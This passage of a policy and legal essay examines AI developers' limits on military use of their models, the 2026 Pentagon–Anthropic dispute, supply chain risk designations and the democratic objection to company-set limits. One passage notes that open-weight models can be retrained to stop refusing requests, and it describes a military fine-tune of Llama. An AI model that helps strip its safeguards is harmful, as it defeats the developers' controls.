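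The AI companies distinguish between the two systems in their own wording. Under Google's contract, as quoted by PYMNTS, the model "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control".

| | Drone that attacks by itself after launch | Officer approves each target within seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban | Forbidden | Allowed |
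| OpenAI's published contract terms | Forbidden where law or Department policy requires human control | Apparently allowed |
| Google's reported contract terms | Discouraged, unless the oversight is "appropriate" | Depends on what "appropriate" means |

Google's clause is the only one of the three that mentions target selection, so its wording covers more than Anthropic's. But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and the government has a lot of influence over what counts as appropriate. The grammar is also ambiguous, so the condition might apply to domestic mass surveillance too, which would permit such surveillance with enough supervision.

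The definition matters because the best-known military use of language models falls in the second column. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in Iran. A ban on the last step, in which a machine attacks by itself, does not restrict most of this work.

A developer could define its limit by what the human reviewer is able to do, for example by requiring that the reviewer has enough time, sees the evidence behind the suggestion and is free to reject it. Time is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000 attacks that Claude reportedly helped to organise in the first 24 hours of the war would have taken about 167 hours, or seven officers working around the clock. The records would also show whether the review was real. If a model is known to be wrong about 3 per cent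 of the time, careful reviewers should reject something like 30 of every 1,000 suggestions, and a unit that rejects none is not reviewing them. The military would hold those records, however, so the developer would still need the right to see a summary.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to run. Anyone can then run these open-weight models on their own computers without going through the developer. The licence may forbid military use, but the developer can't read users' prompts or cut off their access. Users can also retrain a model so that it stops refusing requests.

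Meta's terms for Llama, its family of open-weight models, prohibited military uses and espionage, but they did not stop Chinese researchers from building a military tool on a version of Llama 2. In June 2024 the researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on the tool, called ChatBIT. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders. When Reuters reported on the paper that November, Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it could do very little else. Reuters could not establish how capable the tool was, and building a prototype is a long way from using it in the field.

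A few days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models became the world's standard. In practice, its ban on military use had restricted only the customers who cared about Meta's terms, and most of them were in the United States. A developer that seriously objects to a military use has to act before it publishes the weights, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by not publishing the weights.

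### How long the limits have lasted

Developers can also drop their own limits, and several have. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept a rule against using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted broad principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two years later it signed the contract allowing use for all lawful purposes.

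Google's pledge lasted longer. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on Project Maven, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. Google's new principles instead referred to human oversight and respect for international law. When Google signed the classified contract in April 2026, a spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company supported work such as logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The contract reportedly goes beyond these uses, which hardly anyone objects to, and covers "any lawful government purpose".

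Anthropic loosened its terms by making exceptions. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, which its general policy did not allow. It said it had tailored the exceptions to beneficial uses by agencies with legal authority for them, such as warning of military activity early enough that diplomats might prevent it. It still banned the design or use of weapons and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the military policy permitted offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic was soon defending only two bans.

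Some of these changes may be corrections rather than backsliding. OpenAI's original ban was so broad that it arguably ruled out helping a navy protect its hospitals' computers. But all three companies relaxed their rules as they moved into defence work, and some of them cite competition as one reason. Anthropic also weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to release. Gantt quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The same reasoning would apply to a limit on military use.

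Gantt expects that the pressure on Anthropic will grow after it sells shares to the public, since shareholders may not want to pay for an expensive principle. Abiri blames the design of companies rather than bad faith, and points out that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient. That fits most of the record, but Anthropic's two bans are an exception so far. They became extremely inconvenient in February, and the company kept them even though it lost its defence business. A limit may last better when it is narrow and the company has defended it in public, because dropping it would then be embarrassing, though one case over less than a year is weak evidence for this.

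Developers could make quiet reversals harder. The public learned of OpenAI's 2024 change because a journalist compared the old and new policies. A developer could promise in its contracts and on its website to give six months' notice and its reasons before it loosens a limit. It could still change its mind, but staff, customers and lawmakers would have time to object.

### What an unenforceable term can still do

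The Department spent months trying to remove Anthropic's two bans even though Anthropic could not enforce them, which suggests that the bans mattered to the Department. The most likely explanation is that officials, contractors and their lawyers read contracts, and that most of them would rather not break one even if nobody is watching. The Department may also have cared more about the precedent than about either banned use, which would fit Hegseth's complaints about a veto.

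The contract's limits also mattered to the public. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the backlash that led OpenAI to tighten its contract was about whether the first wording really prevented domestic surveillance. Critics could press for a better clause only because there was already one to criticise.

A written limit also gives an employee something definite to report, but it does less to protect that employee. American law protects defence contractors' employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a violation of law connected with a contract, to Congress, an inspector general or a few other official bodies. It does not generally protect people who go to the press, and it excludes much of the work done for intelligence agencies. Breaking a company's usage policy is not necessarily illegal, so an employee who exposed mass surveillance of Americans carried out by legally approved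 means might have no protection at all.

Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200 are the best evidence that a contract term can work without routine monitoring. Microsoft banned mass surveillance, so the Guardian could identify a breach, and Microsoft could switch the services off because it ran them. Anthropic had a similar term but no way to switch its services off.

A developer can enforce its limits only if their wording is definite. Someone who learns that an army is storing an entire population's phone calls can recognise mass surveillance without a lawyer. A breach of Google's clause would be much harder to prove, even for someone who watched an officer approve a target every five seconds, because the Department could reply that it considers five seconds of human oversight appropriate.

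## The objection that elected government should decide

Even if a developer could enforce its limits perfectly, nobody elected it to set them. Hegseth objected on 27 February that the President and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Fortune reported that Emil Michael accused Amodei on X of having a "God-complex" and of wanting "to try to personally control the US Military".

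Gantt makes this objection while agreeing with both of Anthropic's bans and calling the supply chain designation "a brazen abuse of power". That makes it harder to dismiss than when it comes from officials who are punishing the company.

### Why a good limit might still be the wrong people's to set

The objection starts from civilian control of the military. Generals know far more about war than most presidents, but they obey presidents because voters live with the results of a war and can remove the politicians who chose it. Knowing a lot about a weapon therefore doesn't entitle a general, or the engineer who built it, to decide how an army uses it. Thayer wants "those most accountable to the American people", not profit-seeking corporations, to define the terms of war. Amodei accepted much of this in February, writing that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

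The objection also depends on how much the military needs the supplier. If a caterer refuses to feed an army base, the army finds another caterer and its policy stays the same. But Claude was the only large language model on the classified networks until February 2026. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes a defence official saying of Anthropic, "we need them and we need them now". When such a supplier forbids a use, the effect is much the same as if Congress had banned it. Gantt calls this "reverse regulation", because a company is regulating the government.

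O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, adds that the company chose to be in this position. O'Neill is the chief legal affairs officer of the America First Policy Institute, where Thayer also works. O'Neill argues that a firm that sells to the military and markets itself as indispensable can't also claim the right to decide when the country may use the firm's technology to defend itself.

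Good intentions don't give a company a democratic mandate. Gantt compares Anthropic with an oil company that lobbies for laws that suit it. The oil company is selfish, but Congress still makes the decision. Anthropic claimed to be acting for everyone and wrote the rule itself, which Gantt thinks supplants the democratic process more completely than lobbying does. Anyone who supports the two bans can test this argument by imagining a developer with large investments in China that forbids the use of its model to defend Taiwan. If that company shouldn't set such a rule, Anthropic can't defend its own rules just by saying they are good.

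### What the objection leaves out

A company that declines to sell isn't governing anyone, and even Gantt says that restrictions on use are generally legal and common. Thayer objects to a company that gets its product embedded in military systems and then keeps control over lawful uses. But the Department knew Claude's limits when it installed the model. The objection would be strong against a developer that added new bans only after the military depended on its model.

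However, a developer's freedom to refuse a sale is a weaker defence for attaching conditions to one. A landlord may leave a flat empty but may not let it on condition that the tenant votes for a particular party. Anthropic's conditions are easier to defend than the landlord's because they concern what its own product does, not the customer's general behaviour.

Gantt wants "the people and their elected representatives" to decide, but Congress has not decided. The "any lawful use" requirement comes from a memorandum by Hegseth, who is also unelected. Whether Congress has acted matters in American law. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act and weakest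 when Congress opposes it. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where it may be uncertain who has authority.

The Department's demand for unrestricted use probably belongs in that zone. Congress has given the Department wide powers over what it buys, and the D.C. Circuit held that a 2018 statute allowed it to exclude Anthropic. But no statute requires that the military be free to use AI for every lawful purpose, so a company that rejects a clause granting that freedom isn't defying Congress. This reply has limits, because voters elect the president and Congress has always left most decisions about equipment and operations to the executive. Hardly any military decision would have democratic authority if only statutes counted.

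Elections also restrain a government only if voters know what it is doing and can campaign against it. Most of the uses in question are secret, and in July Senator Warren was still asking for the text of the new contracts. Mass surveillance weakens this check more directly, because a government that can track its opponents can make itself harder to remove. The legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that unelected judges should usually defer to elected lawmakers, but should step in when those in power obstruct the political process that could replace them.

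If Ely is right, Anthropic's surveillance ban has a better democratic defence than its weapons ban. Amodei makes a similar case in his January essay, where he calls for a hard line against "AI abuses within democracies", a phrase that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. But a judge, unlike a company, holds an office that the constitution created, hears both sides and publishes reasons. Ely's argument therefore gives a company a reason to withhold its own help, but no authority to stop the government from getting help elsewhere.

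Democracies also allow people to refuse to take part in some government actions. American federal law permits the death penalty, but it also says that no employee of a prison or prison contractor has to take part in an execution against their moral or religious convictions. That law protects individuals, but companies have also refused government requests. After 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency asked American phone companies for their customers' call records without a court order. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest had refused and that larger companies had complied. Because Qwest wanted the agency to get a court's approval first, its refusal is hard to describe as a company making policy for the country.

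The last reply is that the state can use another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists what the Department can do under ordinary procurement rules if it is dissatisfied, such as ending a contract whenever that is in the government's interest, or agreeing with a main contractor to drop a subcontractor.

A government could also build its own model, much as American government laboratories design nuclear weapons, though this would take years and a lot of money. In *Gods and demons*, published by Open Forum, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has long thought it might be better if the most advanced AI were a government project. Wroe thinks states have a legitimacy that companies lack, and finds it defensible, at AI's present level, for the Pentagon to decide how to use what companies make, provided the military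 is under democratic civilian oversight. But Wroe doubts that governments can remain only customers and occasional regulators as AI spreads into the rest of life.

### When a limit amounts to governing

A supplier's limit on military use is most like an ordinary business decision when the state can replace the supplier within weeks, and more like public policy when there is no replacement.

It also matters whether the limit is public, because lawmakers can overrule a limit only if they know about it. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought the 2018 law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Anthropic similarly argues in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's terms.

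Finally, it matters whether the company has restricted a category of use or can veto individual operations. Three episodes illustrate these considerations.

### Starlink near Crimea

In 2022 Ukraine's army depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. That September, Ukraine sent drone boats carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats needed Starlink to steer and lost their connection as they approached. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off the coverage during the attack.

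Isaacson corrected this within days. According to Fortune (2023), he accepted Musk's account that the policy against using Starlink to support an attack on Crimea already existed. Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia* says the excluded area reached 100 kilometres from the coast. The Ukrainians had not known about it. When they found out, they asked Musk to turn the coverage on, and he refused.

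Musk wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation" (also quoted in Fortune, 2023). His statement combined the complicity argument with the argument from catastrophe. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, replied that the ships Musk had spared later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities.

This was a category limit, since it covered an area rather than a particular mission, but it did badly on the other two tests. Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to, and it learned of the limit only when it was already relying on the service for an attack. Musk then had to decide about that attack, so in practice he held a veto. He was weighing one country's chance to destroy an enemy fleet against the risk of a much larger war, which is the kind of decision governments exist to make. Isaacson thought Musk was probably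 right about the risk. However, Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with drone boats again in October, and no wider war followed.

According to Snopes (2023), Musk later gave a different explanation, that American sanctions barred Starlink from operating in Crimea without special permission. If so, the decision was partly the American government's, and Musk could have referred the Ukrainians to Washington for permission.

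The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* reports a worse case from the same autumn, in which Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav while Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces there. Drones lost their connection and artillery units lost help with aiming, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*, which adds that SpaceX disputes the report as inaccurate. If the report is accurate, Musk changed the terms in the middle of a battle without warning the people who depended on them. That would be a very clear operation-level veto, and people could object to it without supporting Hegseth.

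### The missile and the telephone

The claim that Anthropic wanted the military to telephone for exceptions comes from a hypothetical question about missile defence. Michael asked what would happen if Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons interfered with shooting down an incoming missile. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) both describe the exchange, but the two reports and Michael's court declaration do not quite match.

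| Account | Date | Situation | Amodei's reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael's court declaration | 4 December 2025 | Any exception to a ban | The Department would have to call in real time |
| People familiar with the administration, in Albergotti | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles | The Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack |
| A defence official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | January 2026 | An intercontinental ballistic missile | The Pentagon could call and they would "work it out" |

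Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every draft contract it proposed would have let Claude support missile defence. The claim about the drafts is easier to check than a conversation, because the emails exchanging them are in the court record. Both sides may also be remembering the conversation honestly, since an executive could say "call us" to offer help and a worried customer could hear a demand for control.

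An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so it would be extremely dangerous if the military needed a supplier's approval before intercepting it. Writing an exception for missile defence into the contract beforehand removes the problem. The Pentagon's own directive similarly requires senior-level review of autonomous weapons but exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

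A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." That is true of exceptions that somebody has to request during a battle, but not of those both sides agreed on in advance. No contract can list every emergency, so the contract could also let a commander override a ban when lives are in immediate danger and report the override to the developer afterwards. The developer could then object or end the contract, but it could not delay the commander's response.

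### Questions about the raid in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military used Claude during the operation, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). An official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, in a way that implied the company might disapprove.

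Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, gives a fuller version of the official story. Palantir supplied Claude to the military as part of its own software and met regularly with Anthropic. At one of these meetings, soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive, who took this as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Palantir, on principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology, so its executive may have been quick to interpret the discussion as a threat.

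In a milder account, the Wall Street Journal's sources said that an Anthropic employee had asked how the military had deployed the model, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Anthropic called Albergotti's account false and said it had talked to partners only about "strictly technical matters".

Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. According to his memorandum and the D.C. Circuit, the questioning took place during an active operation, but according to the press accounts it came after the raid. If it came afterwards, it could not have been a veto. The District Court noted that the record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the morality of the operation or its legality, and that Michael named no step Anthropic took to stop the use.

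Military planners were understandably worried that they might rely on Palantir and discover mid-operation that another company's rule forbade what they were doing. But Anthropic could hardly learn of a breach without asking. If asking counts as meddling, a developer can set a limit but can't find out whether anyone respects it.

A contract could avoid this by specifying when and how the developer may ask. For example, the Department could confirm every three months, after the operations in question, that it had not used Claude for either banned purpose, so nobody at Anthropic would need to know about the Maduro raid. Neither ban seems to have covered that raid anyway. Many Democrats did condemn it as lawless, which also shows that elected representatives disagreed about it.

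### The more a refusal matters, the more it looks like governing

Because Ukraine had no other network, Musk's refusal had a real effect and amounted to a decision about the war. Qwest's refusal did not change policy and protected only Qwest's own customers. A developer seems unable to protect people beyond its own customers without governing, because a refusal with that much effect is also a policy decision.

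In a rough model, let s be the chance that a developer's refusal prevents a harmful military use. The protection grows in proportion to s. The loss of democratic control probably grows faster, because a supplier that nobody can replace can add new conditions as well as insist on the old ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the protection equals 10s and the loss of democratic control equals 20s².

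| Chance that the military goes without (s) | Protection | Democratic cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | +1.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

With these numbers, a refusal does the most good when s is 0.25 and does more harm than good when s is above 0.5. If the use were four times as harmful, refusing would be worthwhile even for a sole supplier. That fits the common view that nobody should help with a massacre, whatever a parliament has voted for. But if the harm to democracy grew only in proportion to s, no intermediate value of s would be best, and a larger s would only increase whatever net good or harm the refusal does.

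A developer can also interfere less with democratic control, without giving up the protection its limits provide, by publishing those limits, keeping them to categories of use and accepting that a statute can end them. A refusal that delays the government is easier to defend than one that blocks it for good, since lawmakers can use the time to decide. Anthropic's offer to help the Department move to another supplier, by contrast, made the company's position more democratic but made its bans less useful to the people they were meant to protect.

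The government's argument has a similar problem, because its officials gave conflicting accounts of how much the Department depended on Anthropic. Hegseth said the Department had plenty of other vendors, which would make Anthropic an ordinary supplier whose terms it could decline. Another official said the Department needed Claude immediately. If so, Anthropic had real power over policy, but only until the Department could install a replacement.

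### People who have no vote

The democratic objection gives developers no reason to defer to a government that voters can't remove. A Chinese company that refused to help its government watch dissidents would not be overruling an electorate. But it would take a much greater risk than Anthropic did, and Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work. The refusals that are easiest to reconcile with democracy are therefore among the least likely. According to Rosen, Chinese state-affiliated commentators saw the Anthropic dispute as proof that their country's "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian industry to the needs of the army, gives it an advantage. A developer in an autocracy still couldn't treat every military use as illegitimate, because a country without elections may defend itself against an invasion.

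Elected governments mostly use force against people who cannot vote for them. Israeli voters can remove the government that Unit 8200 serves, but the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls the unit stored cannot. An electoral mandate is a good answer to voters who object to a war, but much less so to foreigners living near the targets.

*Should decisions about whether AI can be used in war be left*, an Irish Times piece by the ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger, argues that states and the international community, not individual firms, should decide whether AI can be used in war. Kirchschlaeger wants a United Nations agency for AI, modelled on the one for nuclear energy. He directs the argument at companies like Anthropic, but it also counts against letting one country's defence ministry decide for everybody.

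Anthropic's surveillance ban covers only Americans, even though foreigners, unlike Americans, cannot vote against an American government that spies on them. A democratic reason for leaving foreigners out is that spying on a country's own voters can corrupt its elections in a way that spying abroad does not. Watching foreign armies and officials is also the ordinary work of intelligence agencies, and Congress has repeatedly authorised it. Neither point justifies collecting the private messages of a whole foreign population.

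The gap also matters to America's allies. Rosen notes that they have worried about American surveillance since the Snowden disclosures of 2013, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models through Palantir. British officials could therefore be using a model that Anthropic forbids the American military to use for mass surveillance of Americans but not of Britons.

A developer could instead forbid mass surveillance of any population, as Microsoft does, and still allow its model to be used to track foreign armies and named suspects. American voters might object that this rule makes their spies less effective, and they would have a stronger democratic complaint than they have against Anthropic's narrower ban. But most of the people the wider rule would protect cannot vote in American elections, so they cannot use those elections to protect themselves.

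## What a state can do to a developer that refuses

In 2026 the US government stopped buying from Anthropic. Officials also threatened to order the company to supply Claude on the Department's terms, and then declared it a security risk under two different laws. Many companies could afford to lose one contract over a limit on military use, but far fewer could risk most of their business.

### Buying from someone else

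A government can stop buying from a supplier without finding that the supplier did anything wrong. As Lawfare put it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, agreed that the Department could choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic never argued otherwise. Switching suppliers would by itself have ended Anthropic's agreement, which was worth up to $200 million.

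Trump's order of 27 February went further, because it covered every federal agency, whatever the agency used Claude for. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the agency that regulates housing finance began cutting it off within days. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Lin held that the order was unlawful retaliation.

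### Two laws on supply chain risk

The older of the two laws is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service got into the Department's classified networks through malware on a USB drive. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that run intelligence work, command troops or form part of a weapon. The Secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and inform Congress. The supplier does not get the usual hearing beforehand. Lin presumed this was because most adversaries are foreign.

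A designation under section 3252 does not stop other agencies from buying the company's products or defence contractors from using them for unrelated work. A missile manufacturer could still use Claude for payroll. Hegseth's announced ban on all dealings between military contractors and Anthropic therefore went far beyond his authority under the statute, as Just Security pointed out.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers all federal procurement, as the law firm Jones Walker notes. Under section 4713 of title 41, the head of an agency can bar a supplier from that agency's contracts and subcontracts. The agency head must make the same written findings and, unless national security is too urgent to wait, first give the supplier notice and a chance to respond. The supplier can challenge the decision only in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to fight the two designations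 in different courts.

### How the two courts reached opposite results

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 law uses "any person" instead of "an adversary", and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". A company that openly trains its model to refuse some requests is hardly an adversary subverting a system, but it is a person and, in a broad sense, manipulates its product.

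| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 law |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Evidence of a risk | None that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | Trained restrictions, and a dispute over a military operation |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
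| Lack of advance notice | Violated the company's rights | Justified by urgency, and harmless in any case |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin called the government's evidence slim. It was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. The memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the dangers. Officials also did not act as if they feared sabotage. Michael kept negotiating with Amodei after finishing the memorandum. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had started using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

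Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that the definition in the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. He did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. Anthropic had argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot use old versions forever. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

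The wording of the two laws explains why one designation failed and the other survived, but not why the judges disagreed about free speech. The First Amendment, which protects speech from government punishment, applies equally to both laws. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while Katsas found that they excluded Anthropic over a contract term. Michael's memorandum gives some support to both findings, since Michael complains in it about the contract and the press.

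The two courts were also reviewing different measures. Only Lin had to rule on Hegseth's ban, which forbade contractors to use Claude for their payrolls. Her finding of retaliation is most convincing there, because Anthropic's refusal of a contract term can explain why the Department stopped using Claude but not why Hegseth imposed that ban.

This gives developers less protection than Lin's ruling may suggest. An official who wanted to punish another company for restricting military use could leave the newspapers out of the memorandum and mention only the contract. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued in March that Anthropic's refusal was principled, even noble, but was not speech. If so, the First Amendment, which protects a developer's criticism of the military's plans, may not protect its refusal to help with them.

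The D.C. Circuit is less persuasive on urgency. Hegseth had threatened the designation a week before he signed it, so he had some time to give formal notice. The Department then kept using Claude for months, during a war. That makes the need to act without notice look weaker, though it can be sensible to keep using a suspect tool while installing its replacement. The majority called any error harmless because Anthropic received the supporting papers on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth rejected its arguments on 3 June. But by then he had publicly called his decision final, so an earlier hearing would very likely have been worth more than this one.

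### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson thought the majority had misread the word "manipulate". She argued that nearby terms in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", limit it to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On this reading, Anthropic was not a supply chain risk, because it had told the Department about its restrictions. Bot Mutiny also quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

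Suppose a company announces that the next version of its office software will drop a feature the army uses. On the majority's reading, the company meets the definition because it is a person manipulating a product's design to deny the army a function. The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the majority accepted both findings about Anthropic based largely on Michael's memorandum, and allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" rather than examine each contractor's use of Claude. On Henderson's reading, the army could only look for other software.

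Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedents and with Lin's ruling. The conflict with Lin's ruling is probably the weakest argument, because the two laws define the risk differently. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, although Congress's words when it passed the law point to other threats.

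The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. These cases do not show how many similar requests the court turned down, and full-court rehearings are rare. Unless the court grants a rehearing, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

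### An order to supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would have let the government keep using Claude, whereas a designation pushes a supplier out. It allows the president to require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and to fulfil it ahead of other orders. Wilful disobedience is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. In 2020 Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators for Covid patients.

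Hegseth only threatened to use the Act, so no court has ruled on whether it could have removed Anthropic's two bans. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order when the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the Department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the rule covers matters such as price and delivery and does not let a supplier decide how an army uses what it buys.

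Much would also have depended on what the government ordered. Supplying the existing Claude Gov without the two contract clauses would have required no new work from Anthropic, but training a version to stop refusing certain requests would have meant making something it did not sell. Dorf on Law notes that a company forced to create custom expression may have a free speech claim, under a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a designer who objected to making wedding websites for same-sex couples. Whether retraining a language model counts as expression is an open question.

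Lin treated the threat as evidence against the government, because the Act would have classed Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation classed it as a danger. Both could be true, since a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but a government that expected Anthropic to sabotage its product would be unlikely to order the company to keep supplying it.

An order under the Act would also have changed how much blame managers bore for supplying a model. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, an accomplice's blame depends on acting voluntarily, so managers who supply a model under threat of prison bear less blame than managers who do it for the revenue. A $10,000 fine would not excuse a company of Anthropic's size. The threat of prison would fall on individual managers, who could resign.

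Disobeying such an order would also be harder to reconcile with democracy than rejecting Hegseth's contract clause, because Congress passed the Act and gave the president this power. If Anthropic had defied a valid order, that would have been civil disobedience, and an unreliable model or a gap in surveillance law might not have been serious enough to justify it.

### Whether the threat deters other developers

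The cost of refusing depends on how much other business a developer loses along with the military's. Suppose it earns $100 million a year from the military and $2 billion from companies that also sell to the military. If the military only switches suppliers, the developer loses $100 million. If the developer is also designated a supply chain risk and those companies cut their spending by a quarter, it loses another $500 million. Even a one-in-five chance of this doubles the expected cost of refusing, from $100 million to $200 million. The ban that Hegseth announced would have put the whole $2 billion at stake, raising the expected cost to $500 million at the same odds.

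Lin's ruling removed the legal basis for that wider ban, but contractors may avoid Anthropic anyway if they don't know which uses are safe. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers from the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

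Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation and called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That was probably right for a company of Anthropic's size. But Lin had already blocked the widest measures with a temporary order, and a start-up that depended on a few defence contractors might not have survived until she issued it.

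In the D.C. Circuit case, outsiders filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one, from Joel Thayer, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former national security officials, former heads of the armed services and Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense. Even people who had run the military did not think it needed this power, though none of them had to replace Claude during a war.

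The trade associations' support is better evidence about deterrence. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) came from four technology groups, including CCIA, whose members include rivals that could gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Their support suggests that the industry fears the precedent, although Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic as well as competing with it. Signing a brief through an association is a much smaller step than refusing a contract, so it does not show that any of these companies would do what Anthropic did.

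It is harder to tell whether the threat influenced the companies that signed, since most AI firms were willing to do military work anyway. It may have had more effect on the terms they accepted. Google signed later than OpenAI and accepted looser terms, which is consistent with later signatories being more afraid to bargain, but Google may also have cared less about the terms.

The Department was evidently willing to accept some limits. Within days of punishing Anthropic, it accepted OpenAI's ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, which was similar to what Anthropic had asked for. The difference may be that OpenAI had first agreed to "all lawful purposes", so the Department could regard the ban as a description of the law rather than a rule set by a supplier. If so, the Department was punishing Anthropic more for claiming the right to set limits than for the limits it wanted.

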